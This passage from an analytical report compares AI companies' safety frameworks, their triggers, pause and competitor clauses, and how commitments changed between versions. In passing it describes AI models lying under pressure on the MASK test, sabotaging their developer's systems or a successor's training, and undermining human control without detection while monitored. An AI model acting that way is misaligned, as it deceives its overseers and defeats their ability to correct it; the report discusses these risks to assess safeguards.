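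Only the security conditions apply to further development, and they are flexible. The model must have the recommended security, or Google DeepMind must "otherwise assess" that the existing security is adequate, for example because it matches the security of comparable models or because the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The framework lists the conditions for acceptable further development but does not specify what happens if a model fails them. METR counted version 3.0 among the frameworks with a condition for halting development, but in version 3.1 readers have to infer the halt. OpenAI's clause is clearer on this point, despite the weaknesses of its ending.

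### Meta's outcomes and xAI's answer rate

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, starts from the catastrophic outcomes Meta wanted to prevent, such as an automated attack that compromises a whole corporate network protected to the best current standards. For each outcome, Meta described threat scenarios that could produce it and the tasks an attacker would have to complete. It then tested whether a model could perform or assist with those tasks. OpenAI says this framework influenced its own five tests.

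Meta classed a model as Critical if it would "uniquely enable" at least one of the scenarios, and as High if it gave significant help without fully enabling any scenario. Meta promised to stop developing a Critical model if it could not mitigate the risk, and not to release a High model until safeguards had lowered the risk to moderate.

An advantage of this method is that it ties each threshold to a specific harm. A company that tests only for general skill in biology may not know whether a high score brings anyone closer to a weapon. But "uniquely enable" is a demanding condition. If an attack has ten steps and a model makes nine of them easy, but the tenth still requires a specialist, the model doesn't enable the complete scenario, so it is rated High and development continues. Whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack also depends on what Meta was comparing it with. If another company's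 model would give an attacker the same help, one could argue that neither model uniquely enables the attack, even though the attacker needs one of them.

Version 2 has since replaced this text, so the February 2025 wording shows how an outcome-based threshold works but does not describe Meta's current obligations.

xAI sets numerical limits on the behaviour of the finished system. Its August 2025 framework does cap answers to restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, at fewer than 1 in 20 as a condition for deployment. For loss of control, xAI uses MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure, and requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2.

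The answer rate is a key control indicator. It is easy to understand, and xAI can apply it without first deciding whether a model is dangerous, so the requirement would still apply if testing failed to bring out the model's full biological knowledge. Whether it is strict enough depends on the queries, how hard the testers try to get round the refusals, and how many attempts an attacker makes. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 14 different wordings would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, but Clymer and colleagues' point about persistence still applies.

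The dishonesty limit is harder to defend. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass, and it is unclear why that rate should be acceptable in a system that might resist control. xAI also allows itself to release a model that misses a benchmark if the expected benefits outweigh the risks. Its example is a model that could help cyberattackers but would help defenders more.

### Benchmark scores and overall ratings as triggers

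Magic, a coding start-up, commits to adopting a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards if one of its models scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of programming problems. The system must be in place before substantial further development or public release. If the tests are not ready by then, Magic must halt development until they are.

Anyone with access to the model can check a trigger based on a programming benchmark, and the company does not need a biology laboratory to do so. Such a trigger makes sense as an early warning for a small company that trains coding models. It would be a poor test of whether a particular danger is present, because a model could have dangerous knowledge of pathogens without being a good programmer. G42 instead uses benchmarks to presume that a weaker model has not reached a threshold.

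Nvidia rates a product by its capabilities, its intended use and how much it can do without supervision. The same model may be riskier when it controls equipment than when it drafts text, and a pure capability threshold ignores that difference. Microsoft has capability levels, but it also commits that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until the available safeguards improve. This commitment could cover a danger that the capability levels miss, though Microsoft decides what "sufficiently" means.

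### The main clauses compared

The Meta row describes the 2025 text, which version 2 has replaced.

| Company | Trigger | Required safeguard | Pause clause | Who decides | Competitor clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | High or Critical ability in one of three categories | High: security during development, and in most categories safeguards before deployment. Critical: sufficient safeguards during development too | Halt development at Critical until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Chief executive or delegate, and the board may reverse | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, on stated conditions |
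| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Tracked or Critical Capability Level | Recommended or otherwise adequate security, and deployment safeguards that make the remaining risk acceptable | No release while risk is unacceptable, and no explicit halt to development | An unnamed "governance function" | May count rivals' weaker safeguards and security when it judges its own |
| Meta, 2025 text | Model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario (Critical) or help significantly (High) | Reduce risk to moderate before release | Stop development at Critical if Meta cannot mitigate the risk | A leadership team | "Uniquely" may have a similar effect |
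| xAI, August 2025 | Answers at least 1 in 20 restricted queries, or lies in at least half of MASK cases | Bring the rates below those limits before deployment | METR found no condition for halting development | xAI, which assigns an owner to each risk | A different exception, for benefits that outweigh a missed benchmark |

Among the current texts in the table, OpenAI's has the clearest instruction to halt development and xAI's has the clearest numerical threshold, but none combines the two. Companies that promise to halt leave themselves some judgement about when the condition applies, and xAI uses its number only to control deployment.

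### How the competitor clauses work

A competitor clause lets a company relax a requirement, or judge its own risk, based on what other developers have released. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's clause does cover that situation, but with conditions this summary omits. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may adjust its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

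Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a way that these conditions don't cover. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments". It reviews other companies' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. A rival with weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's existing plan look sufficient, and OpenAI would then have no adjustment to announce.

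Google DeepMind's provisions are looser. When it assesses the misuse risk of a release, it can consider whether a similarly capable public model has weaker safeguards, because its own release would then be less likely to add much risk. It can find its security adequate if it is at least as strong as that of similar models. It can also lower the recommended security level if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. It does not promise to announce when it has relied on a rival's weaker safeguards or security.

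Google DeepMind leaves the comparison with rivals out of its deployment assessment for automated research and misalignment, but keeps it in the security conditions for models in these areas. Leaving it out of the deployment assessment seems right, because if a model might sabotage the systems of the company that runs it, another company's carelessness does not make it any safer to use.

### The dispute over competitor clauses

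Companies justify these clauses by arguing that one firm's restraint may do little for the world. Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards have much lower social value unless every relevant developer adopts them. An attacker refused by one model can go to another. Meanwhile, the careful company pays for its safeguards, annoys legitimate customers and may fall behind a less careful rival.

The invented example from the discussion of block rates shows how far this argument goes. In it, twenty groups a year attempt an attack, each with a 0.01% chance of success unaided and a 0.2% chance with a model's help. Suppose also that two companies offer equally capable models, that a group refused by one tries the other, and that each company's safeguards stop groups independently of the other's.

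| Rival's safeguards block | Company's safeguards block | Yearly chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Company does not release | 3.2% |
| 20% | 79% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 0% | 4.0% |
| 79% | 79% | 1.6% |
| 79% | 0% | 4.0% |

If the company were the only supplier, blocking 79% of groups would reduce the risk from 4.0% to 1.0%. With a careless rival in the market, the same safeguards would reduce it only to 3.4%. Even withholding the model would leave the risk at 3.2%, far above a 1% tolerance. This is a difficulty for the view that a company should apply a fixed standard whatever others do.

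The safeguards still help, because they stop a few groups that the rival also stops. They become much more valuable if the rival improves. Once the rival blocks 79%, the company's safeguards make the difference between 4.0% and 1.6%. A company that had relaxed its safeguards in the meantime would be the weak supplier. OpenAI's clause does not require it to restore the original safeguards when the rival catches up.

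The main objection is that if every company may relax its safeguards when another is careless, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival still lets it drop to just above the least careful company's level. Google DeepMind's security wording lets it drop all the way to the rival's level. This could also happen without anyone intending it, if two firms with equally weak security each cited the other as evidence that its own was adequate.

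The argument is particularly doubtful when applied to the security of model weights. If a rival has published its weights, thieves can already download an equivalent model and gain little by stealing another. But if the rival merely has poor security, thieves may not have taken its weights yet. A second poorly protected model then gives them another target, and once they have copied the weights, the company cannot undo the theft. Google DeepMind's wording allows the comparison in both cases.

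A company also has to judge whether a competitor's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, usually from outside and with a commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI requires itself to confirm this rigorously before it makes a formal adjustment. Public evidence is enough for its ordinary assessment of baseline risk, even though a rival may have safeguards that OpenAI does not know about, or a model that performs well on benchmarks but is less useful to an attacker.

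METR's 2023 proposal also allowed a company to continue because of reckless rivals, but only after it had warned the authorities, among others, about its own scaling. OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead ask how much risk their own model adds to a world that already contains the rival's, and they can call the result acceptable if the addition is small. A company might behave the same way under either approach, but under METR's it would warn governments about the total risk, rather than its own share, and tell them that companies could not fix the problem alone.

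Common rules would remove some of the pressure. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "collective action among frontier labs", combined with government measures, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. By December, OpenAI had proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argued that a developer holding back on its own can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass. Shared limits would also have to bind the least careful developer, because its releases trigger the other developers' competitor clauses.

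## What makes a commitment specific enough to verify?

A commitment is specific if two readers would agree on what it requires, and verifiable if an outsider could find out whether the company kept it. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, warn that readers can disagree about what a company has promised when a commitment is imprecise. They want frameworks described fully enough for an outsider to carry them out, much as scientists describe a method so that others can repeat the experiment.

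A commitment has to be specific to be verifiable, because a checker needs to know what would count as keeping it. But outsiders can't check some specific commitments. Stelling and colleagues quote a clear one from Amazon, which says the team that tests for dangerous capabilities "will report to Amazon senior leadership any evaluation that exceeds" the company's threshold. If the team never sent the report, no outsider would notice. By contrast, Google DeepMind promised in version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025) to update the document at least once a year. Anyone can check this against its dated list of versions, and so far it has never gone more than nine months without a new one.

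The two numerical limits that xAI (2025) set in its August framework also differ in whether outsiders can check them. MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure, is public, so an outsider with access to the model could run it. The limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted queries relies on an internal set of questions that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Publishing questions about making weapons would be a bad idea, but while they stay private, outsiders have to trust xAI's count unless the company lets someone else run the test.

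A commitment can also be specific and verifiable but nearly useless. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". If so, outsiders learn little about loss of control from a pass, however exact the limit.

Outsiders also often cannot tell whether the condition in an if-then commitment has been met. A company's silence could mean either that no model has met the condition or that one has and the company did nothing. The company can remove this doubt by publishing its test results even when no model has met the condition.

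### Seven questions to ask of a clause

A reader can test a clause by checking whether it specifies who must act, what triggers the action, how the company measures the trigger, what the company must then do and by when, who may override that requirement, and what evidence the public will see.

Take xAI's August 2025 clause on what happens if it learns of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event: "If we determine it is warranted, we may notify" the relevant law enforcement agencies. The clause fails nearly every question. A version that passes might read:

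> If xAI's weapons filters block an account's requests three times in a week, staff will review the account within 24 hours. If the reviewer concludes that the user is probably preparing an attack that could kill more than a hundred people, the risk owner for weapons of mass destruction will notify the FBI within another 24 hours. Nobody at xAI may waive the notice. Each January, xAI will publish the number of reviews, such conclusions and notices, and the longest delay, even if every figure is zero. An outside auditor will check the figures against xAI's records.

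The filters, the risk owners and the figure of a hundred deaths come from xAI's text. The other details are invented, and xAI could probably choose better ones. The table compares this version with the original and with Amazon's reporting rule.

| Question | xAI, August 2025 | Amazon | xAI's clause, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | "We" | The team that runs the evaluations | The reviewer, then the risk owner |
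| On what trigger? | An imminent threat, if xAI thinks a notice "warranted" | A result above the threshold | A conclusion that the user is probably preparing such an attack |
| Measured how? | Not stated | By the evaluation | By staff review after three blocks in a week |
| Doing what? | Notifying "relevant" agencies | Reporting to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel | Notifying the FBI |
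| By when? | Not stated | Not stated | 24 hours for each step |
| With whose discretion? | xAI's, over both the trigger and the action | Nobody's, once a result is above the threshold | The reviewer's, over the conclusion only |
| What public evidence? | None | None | Yearly figures that an auditor has checked |

Amazon's clause is firm on most points, but it lacks a deadline and produces no public evidence. The rewritten xAI clause still requires judgement, because two reviewers could disagree about whether a user is "probably" preparing an attack. They would agree on what xAI must do once one of them has reached that conclusion. The clause would also reduce privacy for some legitimate users. If a virologist's legitimate questions set off the filter three times, a stranger would read her conversations.

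### Discretionary language

Discretionary language leaves a company free not to act. Under xAI's clause, the company must first decide that a notice is warranted, and even then it only "may" send one. The sentence that introduces the clause is even looser. Faced with an imminent threat, xAI "may take steps such as the following", so it could take no steps at all without breaking its commitment.

Some commitments require a company to act but let it decide when it has done enough, as when Google DeepMind promises "adequate" security or an "acceptable" level of risk. Others say "we will develop" a safeguard, but nobody can judge whether the safeguard is good enough until the company has described it. Stelling and colleagues found discretionary language in most companies' pause clauses and lowered scores for it.

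Companies can limit discretion, though not remove it entirely, by naming the person who decides and publishing the reasons for any exception. They can also decide in advance what happens in cases of doubt, as OpenAI did with its 30-minute rule for suspected security breaches.

### How xAI's wording changed

The August 2025 framework replaced a draft that xAI (2025) had published in February. xAI (2025) issued a new version on 30 December, but the Future of Life Institute still treated the August version as current in June 2026. xAI (2026) issued another version on 30 June.

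| Subject | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the police about an imminent threat | "Would immediately notify" | "May notify", if warranted | Same as August | No such step, but xAI will file the incident reports that the law requires |
| Shutting down a system that makes catastrophe more likely | "Would" | "May" | "May" | "May" |
| Outside red teams to test safeguards | xAI will use them | No promise | No promise | No promise |
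| Answers to restricted queries | No limit | Fewer than 1 in 20 | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No limit |
| Lying on MASK | Placeholder, with "<50%" as an example | Less than 1 in 2 | Less than 1 in 2 | No limit |

Stelling and colleagues treat the changes between February and August as a weakening, and they are right about the verbs and the outside testing. In August, xAI said only that it "may" show vetted red teams unredacted versions of its publications. It was still using outside testers, since it cited outside assessments of its models' hacking ability, but it no longer promised to have them test its safeguards.

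The February draft was also weaker than its verbs suggest, because xAI listed the police notice and the shutdown among steps it would "potentially" take. Most of its thresholds were placeholders, while the August text at least supplied two real numbers. The draft also applied only to "future models not currently in development".

By xAI's own dates, that last restriction excluded Grok 4, which the company released in July 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that xAI claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details. In the draft, xAI had written that it intended to run a list of benchmarks on future models before release. But Grok 4's training began around September 2024, five months before the draft, according to a data disclosure at the end of the December framework. A reader in July 2025 could not have told from the draft whether the release broke a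 promise, because xAI had not listed the models it was leaving out.

One statement in the draft was easy to check. xAI planned to publish an updated version within three months, and it took six.

The June 2026 text adds a condition for halting development, which METR had found missing from the earlier framework. xAI "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. However, xAI no longer publishes a number that would make a risk unacceptable. In 2025, an outsider could at least say that a model which lied in 60% of MASK cases had failed. The new text mentions "risk tiers" for each category but doesn't list them.

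### How Google DeepMind's wording changed

Google DeepMind made similar changes between version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, and version 3.0. In version 2.0, a model reached one research threshold if it led to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Google DeepMind changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates" in version 3.0 and kept that wording in version 3.1.

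The old wording was not fully specific, because the doubling was only an example and a reader could still argue that 1.8 times was substantial. But it had a fixed starting point, which the new wording lacks. Suppose AI progress ran at a steady pace from 2020 to 2024, was 50% faster in 2025, and reached twice the original pace in 2026. The 2026 pace is then double the 2020–2024 pace, 1.85 times the 2020–2025 average, and only 1.33 times the 2025 pace. If progress speeds up gradually, a company that compares each year with the one before may never see a substantial acceleration.

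The biological threshold changed too. Version 2.0 referred to dual-use scientific protocols and self-replicating agents, while version 3.0 refers to help "in reference scenarios", which the framework does not describe. Google DeepMind also weakened its promise that a safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models. The new wording is "may be updated if deemed necessary".

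Google DeepMind (2025) said version 3.0 "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. The company may now have a clearer internal idea of those threats, but outsiders have less information to check against, at least for the research threshold, which no longer has a figure or a baseline.

Version 2.0 also named three governance bodies: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. An "and/or" in the list left it unclear which of them would act. Version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 added a section on governance, but it is one paragraph long and names no one. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement overall but calls this section "thin".

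The name missing from the framework may not be confidential. Google (2026) writes in a separate report on responsible AI that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. That forum may well be the "appropriate governance function", but a reader of the framework cannot confirm this.

### What a change log adds

A change log lists what a company changed between versions and, ideally, why. Anyone who has both versions can find the changes with some patience, but only the company can explain why it made them. Stelling and colleagues point out that without an explanation, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards, and that this matters most when the change comes close to an important release.

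xAI may have dropped its limit of 1 in 20 because the questions had become too easy, because it now uses a stricter internal limit, or because a new model failed. The first would be sensible maintenance, the second an unpublished improvement, and the third a serious problem. The June 2026 text has no change log, so all three remain possible. Anthropic, by contrast, published its reasons at length when it gave up its unilateral promise to pause.

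A company's log of changes to its framework can be incomplete. In Google DeepMind's version 3.0, the section called "Past Updates and Changes" contains only version numbers and dates. Version 3.1 adds a list of six items but leaves out some changes. One omission is that Google DeepMind now promises to have the framework "reviewed" at least once a year, where version 3.0 had "updated". The company also merged its misalignment section into another and dropped one of the two misalignment levels in the process, but the log includes only the merger. The dropped level described a model that might undermine human control without detection, even while the company monitored its outputs.

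Changing "updated" to "reviewed" left outsiders unable to check the commitment, because an update is public and a review need not be. The change may still be sensible, since a company should not have to rewrite a good document to meet a deadline. If the company published a dated note with the conclusion of each review, outsiders could check the commitment again.

A useful log would therefore include the old and new wording of every changed commitment, the reason for the change, and the first model the new wording applies to. The company should also keep the old versions online, as Google DeepMind does, so readers can check the log against them.

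### The case for flexible wording

One reason for companies to avoid exact promises is that they may choose the wrong number. xAI's February 2025 draft suggested a limit of 15% on a test of practical virology, when the best models already scored 35.4% and expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Its suggested limit on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, was 30%, and the leading model had reached 35%. If xAI had adopted these limits, a model as capable as the best of the time would have exceeded them unless its safeguards stopped it from answering. That might have been right for safety, but a company that wanted to compete would have been under great pressure to drop the limits. Alaga and colleagues accordingly grade a framework partly on whether the company could actually do what it promises.

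Exact wording can also go out of date quickly. In December 2025, xAI relied on its models' basic training to refuse criminal requests to guard against cyberattacks, because outside tests had placed the models below a human professional. Six months later, it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help with developing exploits. Similarly, Google DeepMind says in version 3.1 of its framework that it cannot always predict which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may wait to choose them until a model reaches the threshold.

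A company can also game a numerical limit. Suppose a model answers 8 out of 100 restricted queries, above xAI's former limit of 1 in 20. If the company adds 100 queries that the model easily refuses, the rate falls to 8 in 200, or 4%, and the same model passes. A company could do this innocently while trying to broaden its test.

A framework may be useful even if outsiders can't enforce it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may work better for helping companies learn than for holding them to account. Staff can ask a colleague what "substantial" means and rewrite a procedure that isn't working, but outsiders need wording that stays the same long enough for them to check it. Learning and accountability can also conflict, because a company that expects criticism or a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to write a lax or vague limit.

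These are good arguments for revising numbers, but weaker ones for leaving them out. A company can publish a limit with an expiry date and keep it in force until a replacement is ready. It can prevent the gaming in the example by fixing the questions in advance or having an outside body keep them. It can also give its staff a detailed working document and publish a shorter list of firm promises. Technical uncertainty does not explain all of the vague wording either. For example, Google DeepMind could have kept naming its councils without any advance in the science of AI risk.

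### What companies can promise exactly now

Companies can already be exact about procedures, including how often they test, what they publish and when, and who makes the decision. G42 promises to report the detailed results of its capability tests at least every six months, and it names the four officers on the board that receives them. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company behind the frontier can make ambitious promises more easily because it faces less pressure to carry them out. But a reporting schedule is no harder to keep when models are more capable. METR (2025) has also published a sample framework with wording that anyone may reuse.

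A small addition can often make a commitment verifiable. In June 2026, xAI committed to a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and to documenting the results. This is fairly specific, but outsiders won't know whether the assessment happened. They could check if xAI also promised to publish a dated summary of each assessment within 30 days.

Security commitments can also be fairly exact, because companies can borrow from existing standards. xAI bases its security on NIST 800-171, a published US government standard, and supports it with SOC 2 evaluations, a common type of security audit. Stelling and colleagues found that companies describe their security more precisely than their safeguards against misuse, and suggest this may be because the cybersecurity field has long experience.

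Safeguards against misuse are harder to write commitments for. A company can specify the test, including how long the red team will work and what share of attacks the safeguards must stop. But as the invented block-rate example showed, it can't yet be confident that stopping that share keeps the risk low enough.

Commitments about loss of control are the least exact. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind had no safeguard for the misalignment level that it later removed, and wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". It could still have made an exact interim commitment, such as promising that no model at that level would work on Google's security systems or help train its own successor until the company had a safeguard and had published a description of it.

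## Why did Anthropic give up its unilateral promise to pause, and what replaced it?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. It now mainly promises to publish risk assessments and, in some cases, to have outsiders review them.

### AI Safety Levels and the promise to stop

Version 1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and set required safeguards for each. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of autonomy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before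 reaching the next level.

In version 2, from October 2024, "ASL" came to mean a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon needed the ASL-3 standards for security and deployment. (Anthropic first activated these in May 2025.)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" adequate safeguards were in place. If the ASL-3 safeguards were late, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it had no such measures, it had to withdraw the model from users or, where the problem was security, delete the weights.

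Anthropic had already loosened some of the testing rules that supported this promise. In a review of its first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and had not designed the tests in one domain to provide the required sixfold safety buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2.0 then doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer, because Anthropic thought that rushing made tests worse and that nobody could yet predict such a buffer with confidence. These reasons are plausible, but the changes show that a company can amend the triggers it has set for itself.

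### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said it based version 3.0 on what it had learned in two and a half years. It said its thresholds had proved ambiguous, one firm could not meet some of the requirements alone, and the industry consensus it had hoped for had not formed.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 is good evidence of the ambiguity. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company decided that the model had not crossed one of version 2's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

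The argument about other companies is more contentious. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before the problem occurred.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who now works at Anthropic, gives a personal defence of the change. He expected people to be upset at the loss of "hard commitments", but points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He thinks it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

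That is a fair reading of the old text, but it weakens the case for the rewrite. If the policy already had an exception for careless rivals, Anthropic did not need version 3.0 to create one. The rewrite changed the default. Anthropic previously had to stop unless it invoked the exception or amended the policy, but it may now continue unless it has particular kinds of evidence about its competitors.

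### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, separates Anthropic's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations in the table below use "show" as shorthand for Anthropic's wording, which is that a developer should make a strong argument for something.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
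|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections of the same strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | Show the same for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
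| A model with wide access could sabotage important work, such as the training of its successor | Report on the model's abilities, its behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | Show that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Models automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, test alignment and improve red-teaming | Show that neither state-backed users nor the company's own insiders can use the models for catastrophe, and that the models lack dangerous goals |

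The gap is widest in the last row. Anthropic thinks a developer at this point probably needs security near RAND level 4, the same level that Google DeepMind recommends for full research automation. Anthropic itself plans to do research that might make such security possible, but it will not commit to having that security before it continues.

Even the middle column is less firm than it looks. According to a footnote, it only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in associated documents. One of those documents is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are explicitly not "hard commitments".

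### Amendments to the thresholds

Anthropic amended version 3 four times between April and July 2026 and changed its threshold for automated research twice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, since doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

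Anthropic's models can meet the threshold in version 3.4 in two ways. One is to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

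Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

The July amendment also settled a difficult case. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research far faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slowed it down by as much, keeping the overall pace constant. The change took effect on 8 July, a week before Anthropic next assessed its models against the threshold. The timing is awkward, but Anthropic recorded the change and its reasons, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". xAI gave readers much less to judge when it removed its numerical limits without explanation.

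Version 3.3 lowered the damage required to meet the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, but raised the capability required. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a team make a weapon with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In version 3.3, the potential damage need only be comparable to COVID-19's, but the model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

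### The Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them and to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal just because it cannot reach it. It hopes the goals will press staff to finish, by a deadline, difficult work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

One goal Anthropic set in February 2026 was to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The bounty pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal was specific and had a deadline, but Anthropic judged its own success. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development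 Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports a newer goal, which is to write a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, along with internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. It must include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

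For each threat, Anthropic describes the models' capabilities, the evidence and the safeguards. It then estimates the remaining risk, discusses whether it has crossed a threshold, and explains why the benefits justify the risk. It must also report changes to its safeguards and any Roadmap goals it missed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision.

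Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows what such an argument looks like. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Critics can dispute a particular claim, which is harder to do when a company states only that a model is below a threshold.

In a 186-page risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to catch dangerous requests about chemistry and biology.

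The company may redact a report to comply with the law, protect trade secrets, keep the public safe or preserve privacy. Since version 3.4, it has had to disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees must see the complete report, and they could notice if the public version were misleading.

Anthropic can also continue when it thinks the risk is high. If its case for continuing depends heavily on the risk that other companies already create, it must analyse its competitors, describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. It must also acknowledge any significant absolute risk from its models, even if they add little to the total. These requirements are closer to METR's 2023 proposal than OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's competitor clauses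 are, because the public would learn about the total risk as well as the company's share.

### When outsiders must review a report

A full external review is mandatory only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time, and that review may be private.

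The rules for a full review are fairly strong. The Trust approves the choice of reviewer, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They can publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days.

METR conducted its reviews of the August report before Anthropic had concluded that it met the threshold, and under weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review entirely, although it made no redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study with much deeper access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence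 that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions.

One review of the August report appeared about ten weeks after it, and the other about twelve weeks after. That delay matters more if the pace of AI development is doubling.

### Appendix A and competitors

The remaining promises to delay development are in Appendix A of the policy, and they depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

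If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It must delay development and deployment as needed to do so. But the duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A long enough pause could therefore let a rival catch up, which would end the duty to delay.

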